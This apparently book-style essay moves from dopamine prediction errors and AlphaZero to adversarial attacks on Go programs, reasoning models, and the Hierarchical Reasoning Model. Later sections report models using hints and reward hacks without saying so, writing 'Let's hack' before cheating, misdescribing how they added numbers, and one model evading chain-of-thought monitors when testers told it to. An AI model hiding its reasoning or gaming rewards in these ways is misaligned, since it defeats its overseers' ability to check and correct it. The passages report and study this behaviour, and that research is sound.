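Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that some brain cells signal this error, using recordings from monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine. If γ is 1 and a drop of juice is worth 1, unexpected juice gives an error of 1. The neurons responded to it with a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cue raised the prediction from 0 to 1, and the burst moved to the cue. The juice then gave an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and no longer caused a burst. If the juice failed to come, the error was −1, and firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

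The match was close enough that researchers came to equate the cells' firing rate with δ, as *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes. But neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine signals. In *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017) reviewed evidence that these signals contribute to much more than attaching value to a cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning. The rats learned which event followed which, but the cue before the burst did not become valuable, as it should have if a burst simply added value.

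That result is compatible with a prediction error that covers more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting both neutral cues and rewards.

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues made a more radical challenge, proposing that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause, and that dopamine supports this search. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* offers a similar backward-looking model and reports a finding that is hard to explain with rules that count trials. Suppose one mouse gets a cue and food every minute for an hour, and another gets them every ten minutes. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, with a learning rate of 0.02, the first mouse's association reaches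 0.70 after 60 trials and the second's reaches 0.11 after 6. Across many conditions, though, the mice in the study learned about the same amount in a given time however many pairings they had, because they learned more from each pairing when rewards were further apart.

One explanation is that a cue is more informative when rewards are rare. A cue that means "food in five seconds" greatly narrows down when food will arrive if it comes every ten minutes on average, but hardly does so if it comes every ten seconds. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that this information about timing predicts behaviour better than pairing does. Prediction-error theories could fit the same results if the learning rate grew with the interval between rewards, but their defenders would then have to explain why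 it grows.

An engineer can use a prediction error to train a program even if dopamine turns out to signal something else. The program's success is also weak evidence about how animals learn.

### What AlphaZero's designers wrote down

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play with no knowledge beyond the rules, reached a superhuman level within 24 hours, and defeated a world-champion program in each game. The preprint reports that the chess program, Stockfish, searched 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero searched 80,000. To win, AlphaZero had to make much better use of each position.

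McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, explain how the parts fit together. A neural network takes in the position and gives two outputs. The value is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The policy is a probability for each possible move. AlphaZero then runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations by simulation, 800 of them per move during training. At each position along the way, a simulation follows the move with the highest score on a formula of this kind:

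score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found after the move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that tried the move. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose that after 100 simulations move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.10, while move B has a probability of 0.3, 15 tries and an average value of 0.15. With c at 1, A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.34, so the next simulation tries B. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for every move on the path.

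The network then learns from the search. If B receives 500 of the 800 simulations, training pushes the policy's probability for B from 30% towards 62.5%. Training also pushes the value estimate towards the game's actual result. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

The error in AlphaZero's value prediction is the final result minus the prediction, which resembles Rescorla and Wagner's λ − ΣV more than Sutton and Barto's δ. The search partly fills the role of the temporal-difference error, since it uses evaluations of later positions to correct the choice of move in the present one. AlphaZero inherits the principle of learning from the difference between prediction and outcome from the study of conditioning, but it adds a great deal that no theory of conditioning contains.

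AlphaZero's designers specified the rules of chess, a network with a trunk of 20 layers, the search, some random noise to keep the games varied, and a million training steps. They did not specify what a queen is worth, how to open a game, or when a king is in danger; the system had to learn these through self-play.

Training AlphaZero didn't always produce the same preferences. McGrath and colleagues compared how four training runs, each started from different random parameters, replied to the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening for White. Two runs gave probabilities of 93% and 89% to the Berlin defence, in which Black brings out a knight. The other two gave 89% and 86% to a small pawn move. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good, so neither was a mistake. But even someone who knew every line of the code would have had to run the training to find out which reply a given run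 would prefer.

### Human ideas in a self-taught network

AlphaZero trained without human games, so its network might have evaluated positions in terms that no chess player would recognise. McGrath and colleagues used probes to test whether they could read human chess concepts from its activations. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they tested for the concepts in Stockfish's hand-written scoring function and 116 others, such as forks and pins. They repeated the test at every layer and at many points during training.

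The network learned many of the concepts, in an order that a chess teacher would find familiar. Material (who has more and better pieces) began to affect the network's evaluation of positions at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Standard openings emerged between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, and the network's implied piece values settled near those in beginners' books after 128,000, about an eighth of the way through training.

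Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, provided a partly independent check on the probes. Before seeing any of the measurements, he studied samples of 100 games between successive versions of the program. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps lost to the one at 32,000 because it misjudged material, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety. The probe results largely matched his judgments.

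AlphaZero's chess openings developed differently from those of human players. In the oldest recorded games, nearly everyone starts by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular over centuries. AlphaZero began with all twenty possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down.

McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe that appears to detect king safety may be detecting something that usually accompanies it. Evidence from probes alone can't meet the test of internal causes. The probes also find only concepts that somebody thought to look for, so if AlphaZero plays better than people because it has ideas they lack, the probes will miss those ideas.

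### Teaching grandmasters something new

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lack. They started with positions where two versions from late in training chose different moves. In each position, the search had chosen one line of play and rejected others. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones at every step, while using as few activations as possible. Such a direction might represent the reason for the choice.

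Most candidate concepts were useless, and two filters removed all but about seventeen of every thousand. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves, on positions that exemplified the concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped it on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct the concept, and removed 27.1% of the rest.

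When Schut and colleagues also pushed the network's activations in the direction for a known strategic theme, the network chose better moves in puzzles on that theme. This suggests that its choices depend on these directions.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. One was rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles across the three stages.

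| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated to that square. The advanced pawn left a weakness near Black's king, which in one continuation made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. The grandmaster had played the natural move but called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing it. The same player's score on puzzles for that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

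Every participant improved, but only by five, three, two and one more correct answers on tests of 12 or 16 puzzles. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, so a grandmaster got no credit for a good alternative. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from warming up or learning to guess AlphaZero's moves. The teaching failed for at least one concept, which involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in the first test missed it in the last.

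Even so, the result is notable because researchers extracted something from the activations of a network trained without human games, and at least some of it seems to have made sense to lifelong chess players.

### Beaten by a bad player

The most striking evidence of what people had missed comes from Go, in which players surround territory with stones and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opponent, or adversary, purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters.

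Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting they consider much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

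The adversary was so bad at Go that human amateurs beat it. Yet KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only a move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

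KataGo is a different program from AlphaZero, and its weakness in Go doesn't show that AlphaZero has an equally large one in chess. But KataGo isn't the only program with such a weakness. Wang and colleagues report that people have used the ring attack against several other Go programs, and that Timbers and colleagues, with a similar method, won 65% of Go games against a replica of AlphaZero that ran 800 simulations per move.

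KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 simulations per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a new adversary beat the network of December 2023 in 65% of games, also at 4,096 simulations. The developer added positions from that adversary's games to the training, but another adversary beat the network of May 2024 in 56% of games, even at 65,536 simulations per move.

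Tseng and colleagues also tried their own defences. They alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the final defender could beat all the earlier adversaries. The last adversary still won 42% of games against it when the defender used 65,536 simulations. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the defence had made a low-compute attack much less effective against deep search. They then replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which scans the board in small patches, with a transformer to test whether that design was at fault. The new program lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

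These win rates are for networks from 2024 and earlier, and they don't show that a robust Go program is impossible. Tseng and colleagues think that training against many more attacks, or against a varied population of opponents, might produce one. They ruled out the convolutional design as the cause of the weakness and suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose a mistake they share.

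Rescorla and Wagner's rule makes this suspicion easy to understand, because under it learning happens only when there is an error. If neither copy of the program can attack a ring effectively, rings rarely get captured, so the value network's overestimate of their safety rarely produces an error and training leaves it uncorrected. Anyone who understands the learning rule can follow this explanation, and could even have warned in advance that self-play might leave gaps, but they couldn't have predicted from the rule that the gap would involve rings.

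Schut and colleagues' method probably wouldn't have found this gap either. It starts from a choice the program made and looks for the reason, so it can recover some of what a network has learned but is badly suited to finding what the network never learned. The adversary exposed the gap without anyone having to understand KataGo's network. People could explain the attack once they had seen it, and Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against it. By May 2024, KataGo had been training on ring positions for well over a year but was still losing to them.

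## Fast and slow thinking in reasoning models

AlphaZero's network evaluates a position in a single step, and its search then corrects the evaluation by working through possible continuations. Many psychologists divide human thinking similarly, into quick intuition and slower deliberation. AI researchers have applied this idea, called dual-process theory, to game-playing programs and more recently to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. The theory helped motivate the design of the game-playing programs, but with reasoning models, researchers mostly used it to describe a method that already worked.

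Unlike AlphaZero, a reasoning model also produces a chain of thought, an account in ordinary words of how it got its answer. If people could trust that account, they would need probes and ablation much less.

### Ten cents or five

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten cents, which would make the total $1.20. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that more than half of the students who tried this problem at Harvard, MIT and Princeton got it wrong. In his account, System 1, which is fast and automatic, produces the answer "ten cents", and System 2, which is slow and takes effort, fails to check it.

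Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, kept the distinction but dropped the word "system", because it suggests that the brain contains exactly two systems. They define a Type 1 process as one that runs automatically once triggered and doesn't need working memory. Type 2 thinking needs working memory, and lets a person reason about an imagined situation while keeping it separate from the real one. Like Kahneman, they think that Type 1 processes supply a default answer and that Type 2 thinking may or may not intervene. They say the other familiar contrasts, such as fast versus slow and unconscious versus conscious, often accompany the two types but don't define them.

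Some researchers reject the idea that intuition always causes reasoning errors and deliberation always fixes them. Bago and De Neys found that many people who solved reasoning problems correctly had already given the correct answer when they had to respond at once.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh wanted to abandon the two types. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), they questioned whether four features of mental processes go together: consciousness, efficiency, intention and control. Each feature can be present or absent, which allows sixteen combinations, but the standard view predicts only two. An experienced driver who decides to go home, for example, is driving intentionally and can stop at will, yet steers with little effort and may remember nothing of the trip. Nobody has shown that the four features correlate, a point Melnikoff and Bargh repeated in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018)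 when Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues objected.

The objectors had replied that dual-process theory needs only one defining difference between the two types of thinking, not two bundles of features. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature is useless for prediction if it correlates with no other features, and they quoted papers in which their opponents keep listing the bundled features. The quotations are embarrassing for the objectors, but the claim about prediction seems too strong. If Type 2 thinking needs working memory, then people who have to remember a string of digits while solving the bat-and-ball problem should answer "ten cents" more often. Sherman and Klein (2023) argue that researchers have to test how far a given process has the features of either system. That is sensible advice for engineers too, since a program can be slow without otherwise resembling human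 deliberation.

### Search that trains intuition

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) began with dual-process theory. They pointed out that a game player's intuition suggests which moves to study, and that repeated study gradually improves the intuition. Many programs that learned to play games from rewards had only the intuition, a network that chose moves without looking ahead.

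Their method, Expert Iteration, uses essentially the same training loop as AlphaZero, which dates from the same year. The network learns to imitate a tree search and then guides that search. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board. After training, the network on its own won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. A search guided by the network beat the plain search in 97% of games, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%.

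Psychology gave Anthony and colleagues a reason to connect the parts this way, and tree search has at least one defining feature of Type 2 thinking, since it simulates moves that nobody has played. But they also describe their method as an extension of imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert. That description explains, without reference to people, why the method works.

### Training DeepSeek-R1 by reward

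In 2022 researchers found that language models solve more problems when the prompt contains worked examples, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step". A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next one. But whatever it writes becomes part of its input. To multiply 24 by 17, a model can write that 24 × 10 is 240 and 24 × 7 is 168, and then it only has to add the two results.

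The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to do this without showing it how. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the procedure for a first version, R1-Zero, which started from an ordinary language model.

1. *Ask.* Each training step uses 32 questions with answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics and coding. The prompt tells the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
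2. *Sample.* The model writes 16 responses to each question. They differ because the choice of each token is partly random.
3. *Score.* Simple rules reward a correct final answer and a response that keeps the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. Nothing scores the quality of the reasoning.
4. *Compare.* The program subtracts the average score of the 16 responses from each score and divides by their standard deviation. If all of them follow the format, 4 earn a point for the right answer and 12 don't, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
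5. *Adjust.* Training makes the text of the above-average responses more likely and the text of the others less likely, within limits that keep each change small.

The group average works much like the prediction in Rescorla and Wagner's rule. A correct answer counts for more on a question the model usually gets wrong. If all 16 responses earn the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

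Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although no reward was based on length. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often, as it wrote that it should go back and check a step.

The training suggests a simpler explanation for the checking than System 2 switching on. The original model had learned from huge amounts of human writing, which includes people checking their work. Responses that contained checking ended in correct answers more often, so rewarding correct answers made such responses more common. This explains why the text changed, but not what the network computes while it writes "wait".

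DeepSeek-AI had deliberately left human reasoning patterns out of the reward training because it suspected they would limit what the model could discover. This is very close to Sutton's advice in *The Bitter Lesson*. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the company brought human patterns back for the released model, R1, by adding thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for staying in one language, which made the model slightly worse at its tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the next stage used about 800,000 examples, made up of the model's own best responses and material on other subjects.

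In the last round of reward training for R1, DeepSeek scored helpfulness from the final summary alone but harmlessness from the whole response, including the reasoning. The company trained the reasoning partly to be readable and partly to look harmless, which matters to anyone who treats it as evidence of how the model works.

None of this came from dual-process theory, but people soon applied the theory's labels to it. *Learning to Play* (2026) matches System 1 with learning and neural networks, and System 2 with planning and symbols. A reasoning model doesn't fit this scheme, because a single network produces both the quick answer and the long reasoning, one token at a time.

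The comparison fits better for working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. This matches one of Evans and Stanovich's defining features of Type 2 thinking. The comparison also predicts that a model without its chain of thought will fail on hard problems before easy ones, but the same prediction follows from the transformer's limited number of layers, without any theory of Type 2 thinking.

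### What people can report about their own thinking

Long before language models existed, psychologists questioned whether to believe people's descriptions of their own thinking. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and he wanted people to tie a weight to one and set it swinging. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it swung a little. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when he asked how they had got the idea.

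Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected cases like this in 1977 and added some of their own. They asked people to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choice and instead offer a plausible theory, often the same one a stranger would offer about them.

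Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the co-creator of the General Problem Solver, replied in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports about their thinking depends on what they have to report. People who say aloud what they are attending to while they work are usually accurate, though they leave things out. If they have to explain why they did something, or recall it much later, they fill in the gaps by guessing. Maier's subjects may never have attended to the cord, in which case they had nothing to report. On this view, Newell and Simon could trust what people said while solving the Tower of Hanoi, but should have been more careful with explanations given afterwards.

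A language model can misreport how it reached an answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson found that people do. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using attribution graphs, a method of tracing which internal features influence one another. They found two parallel processes. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other determined that its last digit must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

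The model need not have been lying, because nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1, but the method it used developed because it helped the model get sums right.

Unlike that explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer. This makes it more like thinking aloud, and Ericsson and Simon's argument gives some reason to trust it more. It also has an advantage over human speech, because on hard problems the text is part of the computation. A model's later steps take its earlier text as input, while people mostly have the same thoughts whether or not they say them. The text can still omit some of what the model computed.

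### Hints that models use without mentioning

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using an experiment much like Maier's. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The share of these cases in which it did is a measure of faithfulness, meaning how well the stated reasoning matches what produced the answer.

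Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful chains of thought, which used the hint without acknowledging it, were longer than faithful ones, so a lack of space wasn't the problem. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a hint showed how to earn the reward without solving the task. The models came to rely on the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time in most settings.

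Young repeated the main experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and the same kinds of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a judge that accepted more responses as acknowledgements may explain the increase.

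He used two methods to decide what counted as an acknowledgement. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three other models judged only the cases where the program found none. For some hints, the methods disagree so much that they seem to measure different things.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
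|---|---|---|
| It had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

If a model writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then answers B, the word search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for dependence may decide that the reasoning didn't determine the answer. Neither method is obviously wrong, so a single percentage for a model's faithfulness is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Young also compared one run with the hint to one run without it, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint, in which case the model had no influence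 to acknowledge.

A word search found traces of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more ordinary explanation is that short replies to multiple-choice questions don't normally include what influenced the answer. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who sees the reasoning.

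Other work from 2026 goes beyond hints. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency, describes a test based on the reason the model gives. If the model writes that it rejected a loan because the applicant's income was too low, the researcher raises the income and checks whether the decision changes. This applies the test of prediction to the model's own explanation. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean keeping to a source text, and reports that models can depart from the source in the same way while writing quite different reasoning. When they did, Claude Sonnet's reasoning usually argued that the source was misinformation, while GPT-4o's typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure.

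Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. It can justify an answer the model had already reached, accompany a useful computation without describing it, or carry information in a form readers don't notice. Each needs its own test, and no leading developer reports results for all three. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that existing measures are tied to particular tasks, so a good score on one task may not carry over to another.

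In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which can't describe their thinking. Researchers could then depend less on what models write about themselves.

### Whether to rely on readable reasoning

A chain of thought can be useful even if it leaves out some of the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want developers to run automated monitors that read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. Some models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and a monitor that checks only their actions could miss the cheating.

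A model may write out its reasoning because it has to or only because it tends to. On a hard enough task, it has to use the text as working memory, so at least part of its reasoning appears there. On an easier task, it may write out its reasoning from habit, which can change. Experiments that give a model a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, mostly measure habit, because the model can use the hint without writing anything down. Low scores on these experiments therefore don't show that a model could plan a complicated attack without revealing any of the plan in its written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also argues that models need to write out some of their reasoning on difficult tasks, but warns that this could change.

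Even so, a clean-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Korbak and colleagues accept that some harmful acts need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require written steps as models do more of their reasoning in their activations. They add that ordinary development could make the text less informative. With enough reward training, it may drift away from readable English. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the text may look good but reflect the model's decisions less accurately. That is a reason to be uneasy about how DeepSeek scored harmlessness.

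Some of this decline has since appeared. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to try. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also found that Astra can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. They also report that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible.

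OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging if the flags were based on the model's actions, but if they were based partly on its reasoning, some of the drop could reflect the loss of monitorability. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core goal, but concludes that developers also need ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

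The two positions are closer than they look, since Korbak and colleagues always presented monitoring as one safeguard among several. They differ more over what a developer should do when a model's reasoning becomes less readable. Korbak and colleagues suggested that the developer might return to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI reported the decline, expanded its monitoring and released Astra. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to keep reasoning readable, and they want outside evaluators to have access to the full reasoning text and details of the model's design.

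Korbak and colleagues' argument about working memory applies to a standard transformer, in which long reasoning has to pass through text. News reports in September claimed that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which can do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until their models' reasoning had no readable steps.

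## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Some AI researchers want models to reason without writing out their steps. In June 2025, a team at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that solves puzzles entirely in its activations and outputs only the finished grid. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a written chain of thought is a crutch, because one wrong step can derail it and because the brain reasons at length without constantly putting its thoughts into words. They modelled HRM on the way the brain divides work between slow and fast regions. It has 27 million parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, and it learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples.

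HRM produces no reasoning text, so anyone who wants to know how it works has to experiment on it. Sapient made that easy by publishing the code and trained parameters.

### Two modules inside a loop

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits its computation, so HRM runs the same few layers many times. Wang and colleagues took three ideas from neuroscience: higher brain regions combine information over longer periods than lower ones, the regions work at different speeds, and feedback connections let the brain refine a first attempt. They add that HRM's parts don't correspond to particular brain rhythms.

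HRM has two modules, each a four-layer transformer of the same design. The high-level module's intended job is slow, abstract planning, and the low-level module's is fast, detailed calculation. Each keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates as it works:

L ← f(L, H, x)

H ← g(H, L)

L and H are the low-level and high-level states, x is the puzzle, and f and g are the two modules. One pass through a Sudoku goes like this.

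1. The low-level module updates L twice, while H stays fixed.
2. The high-level module updates H once, using the new L.
3. Both modules repeat steps 1 and 2.
4. An output layer turns H into a digit for every cell.

The different speeds are meant to keep the computation going for longer. A network that feeds its state back into itself tends to settle quickly, after which further steps change very little. In HRM, each update of the high-level module gives the low-level module a new problem to work on.

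An outer loop repeats these inner cycles for up to 16 passes, and each new pass starts from the states that the last one produced. One pass sends the puzzle through 24 layers in total, so 16 passes amount to 384. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and immediately adjusts the parameters.

A halting signal determines when HRM stops. After each pass, HRM estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. Stopping is worth 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 if it isn't, while continuing is worth the higher of the two estimates after the next pass. If the estimates are 0.4 for stopping and 0.7 for continuing, HRM continues. Wang and colleagues liken this to how the brain switches between System 1 and System 2. But Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that the released code uses the signal only in training.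 At test time, HRM almost always runs all 16 passes, however easy the puzzle.

HRM solved 55.0% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, where a good solving program has to backtrack from an average of 22 wrong guesses per puzzle. It also found the shortest path through 74.5% of large mazes. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on both tasks, and so did an ordinary transformer of HRM's size trained on the same examples. The comparison with the transformer is limited evidence for the brain-inspired design, because HRM differed in both its pair of modules and its outer loop, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

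### The comparison with mouse cortex

Wang and colleagues also looked for a sign that HRM had come to resemble a brain. In mice, the activity of higher cortical areas varies in more independent ways than that of sensory areas. Neuroscientists measure this with the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If two directions each have a variation of 5, the ratio is 100/50, or 2. It falls to 100/82, or about 1.2, when the variations are 9 and 1, because nearly all the activity then lies along one direction.

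While the trained HRM solved Sudokus, its high-level state had a participation ratio of 89.95 and its low-level state had one of 30.22. The first is about 2.98 times the second, compared with about 2.25 times in mouse cortex. In an untrained HRM with random parameters, the two values were nearly equal, at 40.75 and 42.09.

This control shows that the difference comes from training, not from the wiring alone. The difference is still weak evidence for the brain theory, because with only two modules, a difference unrelated to brains would fit the theory half the time. The high-level state might also be more varied just because it has to hold the answer, which is different for every puzzle. Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational and leave open whether HRM needs this difference to work.

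### ARC Prize takes the model apart

HRM's most publicised result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are fairly easy for people but had been hard for AI systems. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one pair, a blue shape might become its mirror image in red. The solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right in one of them. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks that often combine several rules.

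ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. By then, according to ARC Prize, posts about HRM had drawn more than 4 million views. Sapient had claimed 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks (the HRM paper gives 40.3%). On 100 hidden tasks, HRM scored 32%. ARC Prize thought the drop was on the high side of normal but found the result impressive for such a small model, since a model that had only fitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not count as meaningful progress.

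The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the two modules with a plain transformer with the same number of parameters and kept everything else, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's, although nobody had tuned the transformer. HRM also does more computation, because it runs its modules several times per pass. This may explain part of its small lead, which weakens the case for the hierarchy. Running either module more or fewer times than in the original settings made HRM worse, which supports the use of inner cycles.

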